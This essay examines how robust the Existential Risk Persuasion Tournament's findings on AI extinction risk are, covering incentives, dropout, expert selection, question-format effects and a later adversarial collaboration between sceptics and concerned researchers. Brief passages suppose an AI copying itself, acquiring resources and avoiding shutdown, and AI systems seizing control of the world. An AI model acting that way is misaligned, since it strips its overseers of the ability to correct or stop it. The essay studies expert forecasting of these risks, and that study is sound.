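# How robust are the AI-risk findings of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

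## How the tournament worked and what it found about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a study in which 169 people estimated the chances that nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) or some other danger would devastate humanity by 2100, and then spent four months trying to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% (about 1 in 260) among generalists with a record of accurate forecasts and 3% (about 1 in 33) among AI experts. An estimate of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, would be about eight times as large using the experts' median.

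FRI's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose earlier government-funded tournaments identified the people now known as superforecasters. Over a year or two, they had given unusually accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. That record covers only short horizons, and most research on forecasting skill uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. AI extinction by 2100 falls well outside both ranges.

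The panel had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI counted an expert as a domain expert only on questions in that person's own field, so the 3% comes from 29 people, while 88 superforecasters answered the same question. (In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar put the panel at 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The count of 88 superforecasters, from the same post, shows that the two figures are the wrong way round.)

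### The four stages

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director and an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the first stage, each participant forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI combined these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments before updating again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The headline results are the final forecasts.

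Participants submitted their forecasts and reasons on an online platform, writing more than five million words in all. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of shorter-run questions.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the 2022 call for participants from Tetlock's team, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, with the amount depending on engagement and accuracy.

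For questions that would resolve soon, FRI held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by reporting what they believe. Under the quadratic rule, the simplest example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q* pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so reporting a higher or lower probability costs the forecaster money on average.

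None of this works for questions about 2100. Few people will change their behaviour for a small bonus 78 years away, and nobody could collect it if humanity went extinct. If humanity is alive in 2100, the quadratic penalty will be 0.0009 for a 3% forecast and about 0.00001 for a 0.38% forecast, a difference so small that one question could hardly be used to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and usable proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

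FRI used reciprocal scoring instead. On each long-run question, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the domain experts would each say. FRI scored the two predictions against the groups' actual answers. Having to predict the views of careful, well-informed people is meant to give participants a reason to think the question through. This incentive depends heavily on whose views they are predicting. Someone paid to guess what a random passer-by in New York thinks about a complicated topic might sensibly answer 50%.

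There is some evidence for the method. Karger and co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them short-run questions whose answers later became known. One group got no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. It is unknown whether this holds for events decades away.

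For the long-run forecasts, participants were paid for their predictions of other people's forecasts. The numbers that FRI mainly reports, including the 0.38% and the 3%, are the participants' own beliefs, which Karger told Rodriguez and Harris were unincentivised. Hadshar's description of the long-run forecasts as incentivised through reciprocal scoring is therefore only loosely true.

Persuasion had its own prizes. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid cash to the winners.

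### What counted as extinction, and what the groups forecast

FRI spent about six months writing definitions, since earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For the AI questions, AI had to be the cause.

The 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction influenced the debate. One team pointed out that 5,000 is a very small number, since two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Other teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places who posed no threat to it. So the extinction forecasts are partly judgements about how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people. A disaster that ended civilisation but left a million survivors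 would count only as a catastrophe. The forecasts are therefore not directly comparable with the best-known earlier estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for unaligned AI over roughly a century, which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

These are the medians that Hadshar reported:

| AI outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
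| Catastrophe | 30 domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The proportional gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction is widest for the nearest date. The experts' probability was 200 times as high for 2030 and eight times as high for 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, it was between five and six times as high.

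The superforecasters rated AI the most likely single cause of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear war, though they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe (4%). When FRI asked where an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk should go, both groups gave AI the largest share. The two groups also gave nearly the same estimate, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the historical record supplies a base rate, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk.

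The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put narrow 95% confidence intervals around its medians. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper bound is only about twice the lower bound for superforecasters and about three times for domain experts. A commenter under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explained that such an interval covers uncertainty about what the median member of the group would forecast, but leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Someone who thinks "3%, but it could easily be 0.1% or 20%" contributes only the 3%. For a large random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a median is roughly 1/(2*f*√*n*), where *f* is the density of answers near the middle. If many people round to the same figure, *f* is high and the interval shrinks, however unsure they all are.

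The median can also shift with fairly small changes in who is included. The 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. The 21 domain experts who answered had a median of 2%, compared with 3% for the full group.

The reciprocal scores give only weak support to the lower estimates of AI risk. The people who scored best did give lower risks. In the top fifth, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the five domain experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. But superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting the forecasts of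 other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

### Odds instead of percentages

A side experiment casts doubt on estimates of very small probabilities, because people's answers changed greatly with the format of the question. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages and gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. That put them between the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", on a form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for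 extinction from AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000.

The experiment changed both the odds format and the list of examples, so it cannot separate their effects. When FRI later removed the rarest examples, several respondents picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have been anchoring on it, or they may have meant only "very unlikely" and had no particular figure in mind. Examples can also help. Karger asked Rodriguez on air for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer is around 1 in 50,000.

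Still, if 2% and 1 in 30 million can come from the same people, a percentage near zero, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, may carry very little information. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but thought it could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. As a hypothetical, the commenter suggested that answering in odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Applied to the headline medians, that would give roughly 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, removing nearly all of the gap between the groups as well as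 lowering both estimates.

In the employee's favour, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format did not keep superforecasters from giving very small numbers. But FRI had still not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024.

### How far the debate moved anyone

In the private forecasts of the first stage, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times, even though the superforecasters' median had moved away from the experts'.

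Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent. News during those months may also have made the experts less worried, and more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Across all the topics, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

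The tournament therefore produced two findings about AI that need testing. The first is that people with a proven forecasting record put the chance of extinction by 2100 well below 1%. The second is that months of paid argument between them and the experts did not make the two groups' forecasts converge. Either finding could be wrong even if the other is right. For instance, dropout between the first and last stages could hide real persuasion, but it could not have affected the 0.5% estimate that the superforecasters gave before the debate began.

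## Who took part, who dropped out and how much attention each question got

About a third of the participants left before the tournament ended. In a footnote to their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues reported that 111 of the 169 participants completed all four stages: 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. That means 41 of the 80 experts left (51%), compared with 17 of the 89 superforecasters (19%).

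### How far dropout could move the medians

Whatever the 17 superforecasters who dropped out would have answered, the median for all 89 must lie between about the 39th and 63rd percentiles of the 72 finishers' answers. The median of 89 answers is the 45th lowest. If all 17 leavers had answered lower than every finisher, that would be the finishers' 28th lowest answer. If all 17 had answered higher, it would be the finishers' 45th lowest.

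The experts' median has no such limits, because more experts dropped out (41) than finished (39). If the dropouts' forecasts had all been lower than the finishers', or all higher, the median of the full group would fall among the dropouts' forecasts and could be almost 0% or almost 100%.

The people who dropped out had made forecasts before they left, and Karger and colleagues say in the same footnote that they used those forecasts in the relevant analyses. The superforecasters' headline AI figure of 0.38% must include some of them, because it draws on 88 answers and only 72 superforecasters finished. At least 16 of the answers therefore came from people who left. The experts' 3% probably includes some dropouts too. Of the 32 AI experts, 29 answered the question, but only about 16 would have finished if they had dropped out at the same rate as the other experts.

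So dropout is a fairly weak objection to the low estimate, but a stronger one to the finding that debate failed to persuade people. Those who dropped out made their last forecasts before the debate ended, and some perhaps before the superforecasters and experts had met. They could not update after leaving, so including their forecasts keeps the final median near its starting point. Excluding them could move the median just because worried or unworried people had left. A cleaner test would compare the first and last forecasts of the people who finished.

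FRI does not appear to have published a comparison of the leavers' and finishers' first forecasts, which would show whether the two differed from the start. The closest substitute is the survey after the tournament. In both groups, respondents had a lower median forecast for AI extinction than the full group, so the people who had stopped responding by then tended to be more worried. But some respondents had not finished the tournament, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey and only 72 finished. Against this pattern, one person who withdrew after the first round recalled being sceptical of existential risk in general and finding it tedious to reword the same scepticism for some 60 questions. To this person, the exercise felt a bit like a push poll, a survey meant to plant an opinion.

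### Where the experts came from

FRI contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and company research labs. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. In its 2022 call for participants, FRI invited anyone who had studied these risks "formally or informally", and encouraged people unsure whether they qualified to apply. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI offered places to those it judged best qualified.

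The 80 experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. They ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students in synthetic biology. In the year before, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have been to an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it gives AI risk a high priority.

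FRI warned in an appendix that the experts who signed up could not be called representative of their fields. A commenter under FRI's announcement proposed that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and may also be readier to accept arguments that AI could kill everyone. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but a strange choice for a working scientist, and the 51% dropout suggests that many experts changed their minds about taking part.

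If this is right, the 3% is higher than a typical AI expert would give, and the gap between experts and superforecasters is smaller than the tournament's results suggest. The superforecasters' 0.38% would be unaffected.

Nobody has reported personality scores for the participants, so the argument remains a guess. It is more plausible as an explanation of who joined than of who stayed. If open-minded and worried experts were more likely to stay, the AI experts who answered the final survey should have had a higher median than the full group, but their median was lower. One participant who finished cited having made a commitment, caring about forecasting and wanting the money, which sounds more like conscientiousness than openness. The commenter suggested two better tests: giving all participants a personality questionnaire, and recruiting a third group, such as academics in unrelated fields,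 for whom joining would be just as odd.

A simpler selection effect, which can be explained without a theory of personality, is that people who think a catastrophe is likely are more inclined to make a career of preventing one. Better recruitment would not remove this effect, because people choose their careers years before they sign up for a study.

Some outside evidence also suggests that the panel was more worried than the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Because so many of the panel's members came from effective altruism, they probably knew those ideas better than most AI researchers do. If the correlation exists because worried people read more about safety, the panel overrepresented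 people who were already worried. But if reading about safety makes people worry, the panel's higher estimate may be better informed, and a more representative panel would have been less knowledgeable.

Larger surveys do not settle what AI researchers as a whole believe either. One from 2022 had a response rate of only 17%, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply.

### Doubts about the participants' credentials

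Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and later published an account of it, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, who disagreed with McCluskey about the danger from AI, similarly complained that most of the people worried about AI seemed to have only a surface-level understanding of it.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with FRI's description of well-published researchers from top labs, but both could be true. FRI put experts from different fields on each expert team. One participant recalled that their own team had about a dozen members. If an expert team was that size, around five members would have been AI specialists, and perhaps two or three of them would have stayed to the end, since half of the experts left. Those who stayed may not have written much. McCluskey saw only part of the tournament, and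 FRI has described the experts' backgrounds only in general terms. The complaint is better evidence of how much AI expertise reached the debate than of how much FRI recruited.

The doubts about the superforecasters came mostly from participants' comments. One said they were not a superforecaster but believed FRI had counted them as one. Another thought the selection had not been very strict. A third recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The same person remembered someone forecasting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

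Careless or mislabelled participants are a poor explanation for why the superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk was so low. A few such people usually don't change a median much. If ten of the 88 superforecasters who answered the question did not deserve the title, and those ten gave the highest answers, removing them would move the median down only five places in the ranking. Five places can still matter, since removing the ten people who skipped the final survey lowered the median from 0.38% to 0.225%, but both numbers are well below 1%. Stricter selection may also have lowered the estimate, because the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 0.088%.

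### What 29 answers can establish

The experts' median is much less certain because it comes from so few people. In a random sample, each person has an even chance of being below the population's true median, so the number below it behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. In 32 tosses, the number of heads will be between 11 and 21 about 95% of the time. If all 32 AI experts had answered, the 95% interval for the median would therefore have run from the 11th-ranked answer to the 22nd, roughly the middle third of the panel. For the 29 who answered the extinction question, the 10th to the 20th answers give an interval of about 94%. For the 88 superforecasters, the 95% interval runs from about the 35th answer to the 54th, a smaller share of the group.

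The sampling interval assumes a random sample, but FRI's experts were volunteers. The possible bias is about as large as the sampling error. Across all of FRI's experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup. If the share was the same among the 29 on this panel, about 12 of them had been to one. If those 12 were also the most worried, the median of the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the 29 answers, while the full panel's median is the 15th-lowest. In that extreme case, excluding the 12 would move the estimate just past the edge of the sampling interval.

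The tournament gives decent evidence that this group of superforecasters put the risk well under 1%, but only weak evidence of what AI experts in general would say.

### Some 60 questions for everyone to share

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science is worth its risks, gives the number of questions as 59, as McCluskey did. Many questions had several parts. For example, "Will AI cause human extinction?" required separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Fifty-nine questions with three dates each would make 177 forecasts, so a total such as 172 could describe the same tournament with each part counted separately.

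*The Returns to Science* also reported that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than people spend on an ordinary survey. The call for participants set a minimum of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours in total. Even 48 hours, spread evenly over 59 questions, is less than 50 minutes per question for research, writing, and reading what teammates wrote.

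According to McCluskey, the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. That would allow about three hours for each assigned question, and in a team of 12, an average question would have only about three people assigned to it. The extinction questions got more attention because everyone had to answer them, though people could give a number without arguing about it.

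McCluskey thought the attempt at persuasion was spread too thinly, and would have ignored most of the 59 questions during the team stages to concentrate on a few cruxes. These included when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would become dangerous if its goals did not match ours, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and could not get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. McCluskey's main success was with a person who could not see how an AI could ever understand causality. The problem began to look solvable to this person after McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. McCluskey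 suspected that the same person had other, similar doubts that never came up.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. If so, many of the low forecasts of extinction depended on an expectation about AI's power that the debate hardly examined. That matters for judging the low estimate as well as for explaining why participants failed to persuade each other.

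Other participants described uneven effort. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than ordinary internet argument. A biology expert who thought there were too many questions said they had little to add on AI and had just gone along with everyone else's predictions. (FRI would not have counted those forecasts towards the AI experts' median.) But another participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had lost interest.

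These are the recollections of about a dozen of the 169 participants, most of them writing under pseudonyms in the comments on blog and forum posts. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, and each commenter saw only a few teams. Their accounts establish that some teams worked badly, but not how many. FRI could measure this better from its own records, for example by counting how many people on each team wrote about AI extinction and how often they replied to someone who disagreed. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that critics can always claim participants in such a project did not engage well enough, and asked what the limiting factor was supposed to be. That is a fair question, but those who complained about the question load did identify a limiting factor, the number of hours available for AI.

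### The outside evaluations

In 2024, The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, published two evaluations of FRI's 2023 report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare their criticisms with the changes in the 2025 journal version. The resulting comparison, *Deep Analysis*, is labelled unverified. It is useful for finding what changed but is weak evidence of why the changes were made.

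By that account, the statistical criticisms were that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, the methods for combining forecasts were not appropriate, and FRI had not estimated how far the participants' forecasts depended on one another. Teammates read the same comments and may copy each other, so their forecasts may be correlated. When forecasts are averaged, *n* forecasts from teams of *m* people carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between teammates' forecasts. With teams of 12 and a correlation of only 0.1, 88 forecasts would be worth about 42 independent ones. The formula does not apply exactly to medians, but correlation reduces the information in them too, so intervals that ignore it will be too narrow.

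The evaluation also included questions about whether FRI had chosen its experts reasonably, whether it had considered bias from participants dropping out, and whether showing participants earlier forecasts could have anchored them, pulling their answers towards those forecasts.

The last of these has some support. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median before any discussion was 6%. One participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method of multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, with their own numbers. Another, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that people had treated Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable view, and had not wanted to go higher. Anchoring could therefore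 have raised some forecasts and lowered others. It is less likely to explain the superforecasters' first median of 0.5%, a tenth of the most common estimate on the list.

The journal version seems to address some of these concerns. It has a data availability statement and links to replication files, which may allow outsiders to compare the people who dropped out with those who finished. It also has a new discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously over several rounds and see one another's views only through controlled feedback. In the tournament, forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. Karger and colleagues conceded that this may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds when they have not taken a public position.

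The 2025 journal article covers attrition in less detail than the 2023 report, which gave the overall dropout rate of 34% and discussed the reasons for it. The article has the footnote with the completion figures. According to *Deep Analysis*, it contains no test for attrition bias and no measure of dependence between forecasters, and it reports medians with the same kind of confidence interval as before. Journal length limits may explain some of the cuts. The article may also have already been in peer review when the evaluations appeared in the summer of 2024, so its additions and omissions are not necessarily responses to them.

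## Why neither side persuaded the other, and a longer debate that tested it

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100 narrowed only because the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. If each side had learned from the other, the superforecasters' median should have risen, but it fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. A fall in both medians fits better with one-sided persuasion, or with news that made everybody a little less worried. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the groups also converged somewhat on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but that large gaps remained.

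Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but thought the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway. This is a guess, because those people had stopped answering.

### Tired participants, written threads and public positions

By the time superforecasters and experts met, many had little energy left for arguing. One participant recalled that they had already spent months on the tournament, and that FRI had stopped requiring forum activity after the first team stage. The same person later said other causes mattered more, including bias on both sides and team identities that made people stubborn.

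Another participant blamed the written format. They had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted that it had ever happened in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind a disagreement. Karger accepted much of this. FRI did not put people in a room or require hours on video calls, and nobody had the job of noticing when two people were stuck and finding out why. In some threads, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other changed a forecast.

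People may also have found it hard to back down in front of teammates who had read their reasons, but how much this mattered is unknown.

### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues favoured a psychological explanation. They argued that the deadlock would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise each probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Forecasters soon hear about it if they are wrong about next year, but probably not if they are wrong about 2100.

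Their evidence is that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. In the interview, Karger raised an innocent explanation for the first pattern, which is that an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start. A worried expert who expected exponential progress and reasoned perfectly from that assumption would also look extreme only in the long run.

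The overestimates are harder to excuse, because FRI could check them against the others' actual forecasts. But people who spend their time among worried colleagues may overestimate how common the worry is without seeking confirmation. This evidence also concerns only the worried side, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters weren't persuaded.

Participants who thought AI was dangerous also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and disease. Karger suggested that participants differed in how fragile they thought the world was. If so, some of the disagreement is not about AI, and months of argument about AI would leave the main disagreement untouched. A single belief about AI could also explain the correlation more simply, since someone who expects AI to help people build weapons will raise several forecasts.

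### Eight weeks on one question

When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months of debate, alongside a dozen other questions. FRI had already addressed much of this objection in April and May 2023 by holding an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

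FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had reasoned and collaborated well in the tournament, and all had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give more than 10%. FRI began recruiting the concerned group from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, which partly answers McCluskey's complaint about the tournament's experts.

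FRI asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI-risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, both far more than the tournament allowed for any one subject.

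The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

By the end of the debate, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that could easily have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected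 a typo. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even as their median rose, so it isn't clear that the sceptics as a group moved towards the other side.

This is less strange compared with other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and about 41% said it was complicated.

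### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI considered four explanations for the deadlock: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found "moderate evidence" against the first explanation.

Much of that evidence comes from a survey at the end, in which participants gave the three best arguments for each side. The two groups' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants could report the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could report that it is technically difficult to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment), and that competition may make developers careless.

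However, a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, whereas the sceptics mainly argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The two arguments can lead to very different estimates. For illustration, if extinction requires five independent failures, each with a probability of 30%, the risk is about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a probability of 90%, the risk is about 41%. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quoted only one concerned participant making the argument, but people can summarise most of a case and still miss an important part of it.

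In the interview, Karger said that FRI could reject the engagement explanation and that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But nobody spent 1,000 hours, so there was no evidence against it either. The written report is more cautious and easier to defend. The report allows that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer to reach, and some participants told FRI that the other side still misunderstood them.

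### Why events before 2030 would settle little

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, they could resolve the dispute by waiting to see what happened. Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. FRI then calculated what their estimate of catastrophe would be if the answer was no.

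The crux that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

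The group medians help explain why the effect is so small. A crux can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about the likely answer and at least one of them would change their estimate on learning it. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, a difference of 0.24. The sceptics would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no, a difference of 0.9 percentage points, so a concerned person should expect a sceptic's estimate to rise by 0.24 × 0.9, or about 0.2 points. The concerned group would put it at 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no, a difference of 2.2 points, so a sceptic should expect a concerned person's estimate to fall by 0.24 × 2.2, or about 0.5 points. FRI's median pair must have disagreed more about the answer, or reacted more strongly to it, than these medians imply.

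Percentage points understate how much a yes would change the sceptics' estimate. It would multiply that estimate by ten and reduce the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to theirs from more than 200 to 25. But the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely. Anyone with an estimate of 0.1% has to expect small changes, because a more than 10% chance of ending up above 1% would already imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

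Both groups would react strongly if people they trusted changed their minds. The concerned group's median would drop to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers changed theirs, and the sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that such a change would suggest surprising new information, but they could not rule out deference. Neither group would learn much from faster US economic growth.

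The 5% is the participants' own forecast of how their views would change, and Karger said he had seen no good data on whether people can predict this. FRI also asked about each crux separately, but several could resolve the same way by 2030, and their combined effect might be much larger.

### More agreement about the next thousand years

FRI found more support for the idea that the groups disagree about the longer run. These were some of their median forecasts:

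| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

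So the sceptics did expect very capable AI this century. They thought it would take centuries more to displace humans because some important tasks might still need people, physical abilities might lag behind cognitive ones, training data might run out, and society might decide against using the most powerful systems widely.

The near-agreement over 1,000 years is weaker than it looks, because FRI both extended the period and added outcomes milder than extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The forecasts for the death of more than 60% of humanity give a partial check, since they keep the 2100 deadline. The sceptics gave 1%, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group still gave 32%. A less extreme outcome is therefore not enough by itself to close the gap, and timing probably matters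 a good deal. However, forecasts for the next thousand years are even further than those for 2100 from anything on which superforecasters have a record.

One commenter also criticized FRI's definitions. They thought its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from AI taking power, since AI systems could seize control while the economy grew and many humans survived. They added that "displacing" humans might include harmless cases, such as people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests. FRI agreed that the displacement question was highly imperfect. It had also wanted a broader definition of catastrophe, but had struggled to write satisfactory rules for resolving it.

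The long-run answers do show that the sceptics' low number did not mean they thought AI was safe. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

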